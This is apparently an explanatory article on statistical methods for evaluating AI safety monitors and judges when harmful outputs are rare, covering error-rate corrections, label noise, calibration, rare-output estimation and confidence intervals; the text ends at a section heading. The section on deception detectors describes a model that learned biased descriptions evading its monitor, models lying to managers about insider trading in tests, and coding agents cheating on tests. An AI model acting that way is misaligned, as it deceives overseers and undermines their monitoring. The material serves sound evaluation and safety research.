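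As in the auditor's example, a small error in the FPR can ruin the result. If researchers believed the FPR was 1.09% instead of 1%, the numerator and the corrected rate would both be almost zero. In a calibration set with 1,000 harmless outputs, we would expect 10 false alarms. With 11, the corrected rate is slightly negative, and with 9 it is 0.21%, twice the true rate. Chance alone would often change the count by more than one.

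*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall − FPR is small. In this example the difference is large, at 0.89, but false alarms make up 92% of the flags, so a small error in estimating them is as large as the rate of harm.

The same paper considers PPI++, which starts from the rate of harm among the human-labelled outputs. It then takes the share of all test outputs that the judge flags, subtracts the share it flags among the human-labelled outputs, and adds a multiple of this difference to the starting rate. Researchers choose the multiple to reduce the estimate's variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a similar estimator that adds a correction from human labels to a rate predicted from the judge's labels.

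PPI++ doesn't need an estimate of the FPR, but a judge with many false alarms adds little to the human labels. Even with unlimited judge labels, PPI++ can reduce the variance by at most the squared phi coefficient between the judge's labels and the truth. For the judge above, phi is 0.894 when half the outputs are harmful, so the variance can fall by up to 80%. At a true rate of 0.1%, phi is 0.271 and the reduction is at most 7%.

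With the Rogan–Gladen correction, researchers can reuse one calibration set for several models if the judge has the same recall and FPR on each model's outputs, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. This assumption is strong when harm is rare. For instance, if a new model discusses medicine more often and this raises the judge's FPR from 1% to 1.1%, the corrected rate will roughly double even though the model is no more harmful.

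Having people reread the flagged outputs is often more practical. In the example, they would read 1,089 outputs and confirm 90 as harmful, and dividing by the recall of 0.90 gives the correct total of 100. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would add about 10 cases, and the total would be off by 11% rather than by a factor of 11. The recall must still be estimated, which is difficult because a judge's misses are harder to find than its false alarms.

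### When nobody is sure of the right label

These corrections assume that careful human reviewers can give the right answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is not yet true of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, which are needed to evaluate a detector.

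One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A dog that wants to go into the garden may whine at the door to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or only because whining has worked before. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a loan-assessment model from earlier research. Its training rewarded bias against some nationalities but penalised mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe those applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool its monitor, or only learned a habit that happened to do so.

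Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it described the agent's posture and voice as a novel would. MASK's method would label this reply dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked models how plausible the prompts were, most judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than real users' prompts. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a popular test in which a model plays a trading bot and can lie to its manager about insider trading.

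A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. The same instruction almost always ended the roles in MASK. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false claim was not a lie. Obedience seems less likely, because telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect.

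They considered five ways around these problems:

- Detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent gives more examples, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and how to treat fiction.
- Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clear when it states an intention to deceive. However, they count all unstated deception as honest, so they cannot show whether a detector would catch it.
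- Training a model to hold a chosen false belief doesn't remove the need to check that it holds the belief. If the model also learns to hide it, checking becomes harder.
- Deception that arises without prompting, for example when a coding agent cheats on its tests, involves actions as well as words. But it has more possible explanations, and it may be reflexive.
- Detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception, but without confident examples nobody can test this.

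Smith and colleagues consider these approaches useful but insufficient. They also propose testing lie detectors in games where lying helps a player win. If giving one of two equally good players a detector raises that player's win rate, the detector is useful. This test doesn't require anyone to label individual lies. But the detector might only have learned to recognise a role in the game, so it would also need testing on other games.

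Smith and colleagues' argument applies mainly to claims about intent. If an agent reports a test result that its log contradicts, an evaluator can label the report false without deciding why the agent made it. Smith and colleagues accept that concrete targets like this may be more tractable, although success on them would not show that a detector catches strategic deception.

Doubtful labels also make poor detector scores hard to interpret. In the lie-detection study by Moustafa, Feser and Mai, most probes scored false denials of hazardous knowledge below honest answers. AUROC cannot show whether the probes failed or the models learned the denials as a reflex that has little in common with lying.

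### A few wrong labels among many negatives

A label may be wrong even when people could settle the correct answer. MASK checks each response against one chosen fact. In one example, a church's assistant admitted that staff knew about a rodent problem but invented reassuring details about it. MASK labelled the response honest because the chosen fact was whether the staff knew. Smith and colleagues found that a model judge often identified lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest, and they frequently agreed with the judge when they read such cases themselves.

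When harmful outputs are rare, a few labelling errors can make measured precision very inaccurate. Suppose a test set has 100,000 outputs, 100 of them labelled harmful. A detector flags 90 of these and 90 of the outputs labelled harmless, so its measured precision is 0.50. If 100 of the 99,900 outputs labelled harmless are in fact harmful, the labels are still 99.9% accurate, but the 90 apparent false alarms could all be correct, in which case the true precision would be 1.

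The next table shows the measured precision of a detector that never flags a harmless output, assuming the detector is as likely to catch a mislabelled event as any other.

| "Harmless" labels that are wrong | Precision if 50% of labels are "harmful" | Precision if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.09 |

AUROC hardly changes when a small fraction of the "harmless" labels are wrong. A detector that ranked every truly harmful output above every harmless one would still have an AUROC of about 0.9995 if 0.1% of those labels were wrong.

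Labelling harmless outputs as harmful reduces measured recall. If 100 of the 100,000 outputs are harmful, and the labeller marks all of them and 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, about half of the outputs labelled harmful are harmless. A perfect detector would then have a measured recall of about 50%.

Evaluators can find many of the wrong "harmless" labels by rereading only the apparent false alarms, which in the example means reading 90 outputs instead of 99,900. When they compare several detectors, they should reread the disputed cases from all of them, without knowing which detector flagged which case. Otherwise, the corrections will favour the detector whose flags they checked. Rereading disputed cases won't reveal harm that both the labeller and the detectors missed, so measured recall may still be too high, especially when the labeller and the detector are similar language models.

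If reviewers still cannot settle a case, they can label it "unclear" and calculate precision twice, counting the unclear cases first as harmless and then as harmful. If all 90 disputed flags in the example remained unclear, the detector's precision would be between 0.50 and 1.

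## How can predicted probabilities of rare events be checked?

Some monitors give each case a probability instead of a yes/no flag. These probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. An operator can add up calibrated probabilities to estimate how many events a batch of sessions contains, or use each one to decide whether a case is worth the cost of a review. Scores that only rank cases can't be used for either purpose.

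Evaluators commonly use three measures, and lower is better for all of them. For the expected calibration error (ECE), they group cases with similar predictions into bins and find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of cases where the event occurred. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the mean of −ln f, where f is the predicted probability of the outcome that occurred. The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

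### Low scores on rare events

The table compares four forecasts at a base rate of 0.001. The monitor has the same recall (0.90) and false positive rate (0.01) as the example monitor, but events are ten times as common here. It returns only yes or no, so there are just two probabilities to assign, and the correct values are 0.083 for flagged cases and 0.0001 for the rest.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier | Logarithmic | AUROC |
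|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.001 | 0 | 0.000999 | 0.0079 | 0.50 |
| Always 0 | 0.001 | 0.001000 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Monitor, correct probabilities | 0 | 0.000926 | 0.0041 | 0.945 |
| Monitor, probabilities from balanced data | 0.101 | 0.0182 | 0.140 | 0.945 |

If the base rate is 0.001, always predicting 0.001 gives a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.001, although it doesn't tell any two cases apart. Always predicting 0 gives an ECE of only 0.001. In general, always predicting the base rate π gives a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is tiny when events are rare, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with that value.

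With correct probabilities, the monitor improves on the constant forecast by 7% on the Brier score and 48% on the logarithmic score. The improvements differ because the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, while the logarithmic score depends on their ratios. For each event it catches, the monitor raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.083. This lowers the squared error only from 0.998 to 0.842, but it lowers the logarithmic penalty from 6.9 to 2.5. The logarithmic score is therefore more informative about rare events, although it becomes infinite if even one event occurs that was given a probability of zero.

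The ECE can also hide large errors in the cases that matter most, such as the sessions reviewers would open first. If a forecast gives 100 sessions in a million a probability of 0.90 and only 10 of them are events, the gap in that bin is 0.80, but it adds just 0.00008 to the ECE. It is better to report the highest bins separately and compare the number of events with the number expected (here, 10 against 90).

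### Probabilities learned from balanced data

The last row of the table shows what happens if the monitor's developers take its probabilities from a test set in which half the cases are events. On that set, 98.9% of flagged cases are events, compared with 8.3% in use. The ranking of cases is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.945, but the Brier score is 18 times as high as that of a forecast that gives every case a probability of zero.

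Statisticians call this prior shift: the base rate changes, while events and non-events each look the same as before. Bayes' rule gives the correction. With the log-odds of a probability p defined as ln(p/(1 − p)),

log-odds in use = log-odds from the model − log-odds of the training base rate + log-odds of the base rate in use

The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng described this correction in 2001 for logistic regression, where it changes only the intercept. When the training data are balanced, the middle term is zero, so the corrected odds are the score's odds multiplied by the base-rate odds. For example, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, and a base rate of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999. The corrected odds are then 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

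| Probability on balanced data | At a base rate of 0.1% | At a base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 50% |

Nearly all the scores that would justify concern in deployment lie between 0.99 and 1 on the balanced scale. A model judge that reports confidence in whole percentages cannot distinguish them, and rounding scores to two decimals loses the same information.

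The correction requires an estimate of the base rate in actual use. If that estimate is twice the true rate, the small corrected probabilities will also be about twice as high as they should be.

### Probabilities too small to sample

If a test contains no events, counting them can't show whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. Researchers have therefore studied low-probability estimation, which aims to estimate how often a model produces an output without running the model enough times to see it.

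Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. The event was the model ranking a particular target token as the most likely next token. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, then selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ runs (65,536), too few to see most of these tokens even once.

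Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that favour the target token, then weight each success by how likely that input was under the original distribution. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token even if no real sample did.

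The target here is itself a probability, so the evaluator needs a measure of the distance between the true value p and the estimate q. Squared error is a poor choice. If p is 10⁻⁵, it penalises an estimate of 10⁻⁴ a hundred times as much as one of 10⁻⁶, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

For the same two estimates it gives 1.40 and 6.70, so it penalizes the underestimate more. They chose it partly because it depends only on the ratio p/q. This keeps the most probable tokens from dominating the average, which matters when the true values differ by a factor of 10,000.

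Their other reason was that the loss is a proper scoring rule, unlike squared error on a log scale. Suppose a researcher thinks a failure is equally likely to have a probability of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The researcher minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss by reporting the mean, 5 × 10⁻⁶. Reporting the geometric mean, 10⁻⁷, minimises the expected squared error on a log scale, but understates the expected number of failures by a factor of 50.

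The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite if the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero because it finds no examples of the event. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate q with a·q^c + b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and kind of input, leaving out one token at a time to avoid overfitting. The best method for the four-layer model was then a form of importance sampling. Its average loss was 1.48, compared with 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for the best constant guess. A method that overestimated every probability by a factor of 11, or underestimated every one by a factor of nearly 4, would also have a loss of 1.48.

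### A loss with an adjustable penalty

Parulekar and Liu object that the adjustment uses the true probabilities to improve the estimates before scoring them. In real use nobody has those probabilities, which is why they need an estimate. Their alternative, the shifted-power Bregman loss, stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse it is to guess too low than too high:

loss = ∫ (t − p)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q

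The integral adds up a penalty between the true value and the estimate. At each point t, the penalty is the distance from the true value times a weight that grows as t approaches zero. An underestimate is penalised more than an overestimate of the same size because the weight is higher below the true value than above it. Raising α makes the weight steeper, which penalises underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at zero.

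To average over many events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α − 2 − γ). With γ = 0 and ε close to zero, the result depends only on the ratio of estimate to truth. With γ = 1, an event that is ten times as rare counts ten times as much.

Several familiar measures are special cases. The next table gives the loss for tenfold errors when ε and γ are zero. Its numbers can be compared only within a row.

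| α | Equivalent measure | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error (Brier) | 40.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | Logarithmic score, for small probabilities | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | None of the usual ones | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | None of the usual ones | 0.41 | 40.5 |

The second row shows that the logarithmic score penalises a tenfold overestimate of a rare event almost five times as much as a tenfold underestimate. This may surprise people who think of the score as harsh on underestimates, though it does give an infinite penalty to an estimate of exactly zero.

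Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 and γ = 0 for comparing methods without favouring either type of error, and α between 1.7 and 2.2 for overseeing the safety of a product. For audits of catastrophic risk, where people would accept many false alarms, they suggest α between 3 and 6 and γ between 1 and 2.

The settings for catastrophic risk have a drawback, because the penalty for overestimates has an upper limit when α is above 2. At α = 3, the limit is 0.5, which is also the penalty for underestimating by a factor of two. Reporting a probability near 1 for every event would therefore score better than consistently underestimating by a factor of three. The loss is still proper, so the correct probabilities would score best, but real methods are never exactly correct. An auditor who uses these settings should include a constant high estimate as a baseline.

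### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu reused the models, inputs and true probabilities of Wu and Hilton and added a method called GA-AMLS, which breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It keeps roughly the top 40%, copies them to restore the full number, and moves the copies at random without letting any fall below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the vectors produce the target token. The estimated probability is the product of the survival rates from each round. At a 40% survival rate, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

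The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input, with γ = 0.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, tokens independent | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

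GA-AMLS is best or tied for best at α = 1.5, but QLD is best by a wide margin at α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it benefits from a loss that penalizes overestimates lightly. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and a few of its estimates are far too low.

Both importance sampling methods come last, although they beat QLD in the original study. This is partly because Parulekar and Liu did not adjust the zeros, and partly because they fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved its results. The penalty for a zero depends on ε and on the token's true probability. At the ε they used for α = 2, the penalty is about 30 million for a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ and about 3,000 for one with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The averages in the last two rows therefore depend heavily on ε and on which tokens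 got a zero. The comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD is more robust, and it barely changed when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

These averages are heavy-tailed, so one kind of input can dominate them. In the two-layer model at α = 2, hexadecimal strings account for 93% of GA-AMLS's average loss. They also explain why the averages nearly tie at α = 1.5, even though GA-AMLS had the lower loss on six of the eight kinds of input. An evaluator should therefore report the loss for each kind of input, or at least the median, alongside the average.

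The true values are uncertain too, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its measured probability a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5 and γ = 0. It still did when γ was 1 or 2, so its advantage seems to lie in the rarer events. GA-AMLS also took several minutes per token, while QLD took about a second. None of these models has more than four layers, so the experiments are better evidence of how the losses behave than of which method would work on a current model.

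### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A developer may care more about the worst thing that will happen after release than about the exact probability of one output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use a few hundred queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands.

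Their method uses only the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. It rescales each probability P to −log(−log P). Extreme-value theory suggests that, on this scale, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten queries and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. For comparison, they also fit a bell curve to the rescaled probabilities of all the test queries.

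They report two errors, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome and the absolute difference between their base-10 logarithms. The two can lead to very different judgments of a forecast, as with the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the first section. If the forecast is 10⁻⁶ and the outcome is 10⁻⁴, the absolute error is only 0.0001, but the log error is 2.

The choice between absolute and log error mattered in the main test, which measured the chance that Claude models would give specific instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02, which would make either method look excellent. But the average log error was 1.7 for the straight-line method and 2.4 for the bell curve, so typical forecasts were off by factors of about 50 and 250. The results were better for less rare behaviour. The straight-line method had an average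 log error of 0.06 in a test of whether different system prompts led a model to choose actions such as seeking power.

Jones and colleagues also counted how often each method's estimate was too low, because an underestimate gives developers a false sense of security. In the test on dangerous substances, the straight-line method underestimated 34% of the time and the bell-curve method 72%. They consider a method unbiased if it underestimates 50% of the time. This is right for a forecast of the median, which also minimises the absolute log error. But the highest of many probabilities can have a skewed distribution, with a few very large values. A forecast of its mean would then be too high more than half the time, even if it were unbiased in the usual sense.

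They also scored the forecasts by the quality of the resulting decisions. A team searching for harmful prompts has to choose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

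The deployments in these tests had at most about a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, and both sets of queries came from the same source. The log errors therefore measure how well the method extrapolates to larger numbers of queries. They don't include error from differences between users' behavior and the test queries, which probably affected the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

### Why one must not score only the disasters

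*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on cases where a serious incident occurred rewards people who always predict disaster. People tend to judge forecasts this way after an incident, when they ask which forecasters predicted it.

In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster can know in advance and a larger random part. The outcomes overall follow a standard normal distribution. The perfect forecaster knows the first part and predicts accordingly. The unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution and always predicts zero. The extremist knows the same things as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every prediction. The table shows each forecaster's mean squared error and continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for forecasts that give a whole distribution.

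| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst over all cases but ranks first on both measures when only the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes are scored.

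The effect is simpler with yes/no events. If an evaluator computes the Brier score only on sessions that turned out to be events, someone who predicts an event every time gets a perfect score of zero. The calibrated monitor from the start of this section gets 0.857, because it gave those sessions a probability of at most 8.3%.

A proper score is no longer proper if the evaluator leaves out the ordinary cases. Lerch and colleagues explain that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the forecaster's best report is proportional to w(y)·g(y) instead of the true distribution g(y). If only outcomes above some level count, the forecaster does best by predicting that every outcome will be above that level. The top-and-random sampling used to score explanations of sparse features is a related mistake, since it also selects cases by their true values.

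Judging forecasts only on extreme cases is most misleading when events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster still scores best on these cases if most of the variation is predictable. If little of it is, even the best forecast will usually give a disaster a low probability, so it will look poor when only disasters are reviewed.

Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time gave the best growth forecasts overall, but a simpler model looked better on only the quarters with very low growth. For quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

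Selecting cases by the forecast is safe because forecasters don't know the outcome when they predict. For example, an evaluator can take the 100 sessions with the highest predicted probabilities and count how many were events.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A severity score or an amount of money lost has no single cutoff between events and non-events, and an evaluator may care most about its highest values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers every possible threshold. At each one, the forecast implies a probability that the outcome will be higher, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors of these probabilities. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the thresholds of interest, or gives them more weight. The weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so the score still includes cases with ordinary outcomes and doesn't reward forecasters for always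 predicting extreme ones.

Suppose reviewers rate harm from 0 to 10, and 1% of cases have a severity of 10 while the rest have a severity of 2. The evaluator scores forecasts only at thresholds from 8 to 10, and lower scores are better. One forecaster gives every case a 1% chance of exceeding these thresholds, and another always says 50%. On the severe cases, the first scores 1.96 and the second 0.50, so the second looks better. On the mild cases, the first scores 0.0002 and the second still scores 0.50. Averaged over all cases, the scores are 0.02 and 0.50, so the first forecaster, who is calibrated, does far better.

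In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a CRPS that counted only thresholds above the 95th percentile restored the correct order of the forecasters. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. A yes/no event has only one threshold, so the score reduces to the ordinary Brier score over all cases.

It is less clear that the weighting helps to choose between reasonable forecasts. Lerch and colleagues found that it added little statistical power and could make comparisons worse when few outcomes exceeded the threshold. In one experiment, they compared two imperfect forecasts on samples of 100 from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores increasingly favoured the forecast whose tail was too light. If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gives such outcomes the lowest probability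 always scores best. A developer who uses these scores on a small sample with no severe harm would therefore prefer the risk model that gives severe harm zero probability.

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) defends the weighted scores when only one range of outcomes matters. A forecast may be good in that range and poor elsewhere, and an unweighted score could lead evaluators to reject it for errors outside that range. This argument is reasonable for a forecaster who predicts severe harm well but mild harm poorly, provided the sample contains enough severe cases.

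All of this assumes that forecasters give a full distribution. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers one, using scores that emphasise extremes while averaging over the same full set of cases for every forecaster. A loss of the same kind as the shifted-power loss can do this. It integrates the distance from the outcome over the part of the range between outcome and forecast that lies above a threshold. With a threshold of 10 and an outcome of 3, a forecast of 5 has a loss of 0 and a forecast of 12 has a loss of 16, so false alarms are still penalised.

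### Calibration in the tail

Even a proper score over all cases may fail to detect a forecast that is badly wrong about extremes, because the tail can be so rare that an error in it hardly affects the average. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) cite a 2019 proof that for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. They add that neither combining several scores nor weighting them solves the problem.

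One proposal is to check the tail directly, in two steps. The first step is to compute the occurrence ratio, which is the number of outcomes above a high threshold divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities of exceeding it. If those probabilities sum to 20 and 30 outcomes exceed the threshold, the ratio is 1.5, and the predictions understate the risk.

The second step looks at severity, using only the outcomes above the threshold. For each of them, the evaluator asks how far into its own predicted tail the outcome fell:

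z = 1 − (predicted chance of exceeding the outcome) / (predicted chance of exceeding the threshold)

If a forecast gave a 4% chance of exceeding the threshold and a 1% chance of exceeding the value that occurred, z is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. If the forecast tails are correct, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 1, extreme outcomes are more severe than the forecasts implied. This check uses only extreme outcomes, but the occurrence ratio uses all cases and can be used to detect a forecaster who constantly predicts disaster. A forecast is tail calibrated if both checks hold as the threshold rises towards the largest possible value.

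Each check misses errors that the other catches. If every predicted tail probability is ten times too small but the tail has the right shape, z does not reveal the error, but the occurrence ratio is 10. If the forecaster predicts the right total number of extreme outcomes but expects them in the wrong cases, the occurrence ratio is 1, even though the outcomes exceed the threshold by much more than predicted.

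Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. The original forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model and were too narrow and biased towards too much rain. A standard statistical correction made overall calibration much better. But for heavy rain, the tails of both the original and the corrected forecasts were too light, and the problem grew as the threshold rose from 5 mm to 15 mm, which is roughly the 99.5th percentile. Checking only ordinary calibration would not have revealed this problem in the corrected forecasts, which affects the days when errors do the most harm.

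The threshold must be high enough to represent the extremes but low enough to leave a useful number of cases above it. For a yes/no target, only the occurrence ratio remains, the same comparison of observed and expected events that helps with the highest bins of a calibration check.

A forecast can pass checks of tail calibration, as it can with the ECE, while ignoring all information about individual cases. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who always reports the overall distribution of outcomes. This forecast has the correct tail on average, but it fails the checks once the cases are grouped by the information the forecaster ignored. An evaluator of a harm monitor could group conversations by topic. A monitor that gives every conversation the same small chance of severe harm would then have an occurrence ratio well above 1 on the dangerous topics and well below 1 on the others.

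## How many positive examples does an evaluation need?

Suppose a test set contains 100,000 sessions, ten of which are events, and a monitor catches nine of them. Its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 99.7%. Adding 900,000 non-event sessions would not narrow the interval, because recall is calculated only from events.

Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the sample size for recall is the number of events, and for precision it is the number of flagged cases. The table gives Anglin's calculations of how many events are needed to keep a 95% interval within a given distance of the estimate.

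| Expected recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 0.80 | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 93 | 314 |

If one session in 10,000 is an event, reviewers would have to label about 1.45 million random sessions to find 145 events.

The sample size for the false positive rate (FPR) is the number of non-events. These are plentiful, but measuring a low FPR requires a great many of them. If a monitor raises one false alarm in 100 non-events, its FPR could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The next table shows the resulting range of precision at the example monitor's base rate of 0.01%, with recall fixed at 0.90.

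| FPR | False alarms per million sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025% (lower limit) | 253 | 26% |
| 1% (estimate) | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 5.4% (upper limit) | about 54,500 | 0.2% |

The test therefore cannot distinguish a monitor whose flags are right a quarter of the time from one whose flags are almost all wrong. Uncertainty about recall matters much less than uncertainty about the FPR, because raising recall from 56% to 99.7% less than doubles precision, while the upper limit for the FPR is 215 times the lower one.

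The relative error of a low rate depends on how many times the rare outcome occurs. With k false alarms, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate. To measure an FPR of 0.01% to within about 20%, an evaluator needs about 100 false alarms, which requires about a million non-events.

### Intervals for small counts

The textbook interval for a proportion p̂ measured on n cases is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values are approximately normal. When n is small or p̂ is near 0 or 1, the interval can extend below 0 or above 1, or have zero width.

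| Result | Normal approximation | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 events caught | 71% to 109% | 56% to 99.7% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 events caught | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 99.8% |
| 1 false alarm in 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.18% to 5.4% | 0.24% to 5.4% |
| 0 events in 3,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.12% | 0% to 0.13% | 0.0008% to 0.12% |

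If a detector's true recall is 0.95 and the test has ten events, the detector will catch all ten about 60% of the time. When it does, the normal approximation gives a zero-width interval at 1.0, which excludes the true recall. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true recall only about 40% of the time. An ordinary bootstrap doesn't help, because every resample of ten successes is also ten successes.

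The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate for which the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a result at least as low are both at least 2.5%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the estimate. The Bayesian interval in the table assumes that all rates are equally likely before seeing the data. After s successes and f failures, this gives a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and the interval is its middle 95%.

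*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these methods on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend both. They consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious.

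This advice suits recall better than very low rates. In the simulation, the true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the Bayesian interval assumes. If the true rate is one in a million, 100 trials will almost always produce no events, and the Bayesian interval will then run from 0.025% to 3.6%, which excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval can also miss too often. With 100 trials and a true rate of 0.17%, it contains the true rate only 84% of the time. For a safety claim about a rare failure, the more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval is worth its extra width.

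Small counts also make it hard to compare detectors. Suppose one detector catches nine of ten events and another catches seven of those nine. Only the two events on which they disagree provide evidence about which has the higher recall. If the detectors had equal recall, both disagreements would favour the same detector half the time.

### When a test finds no events

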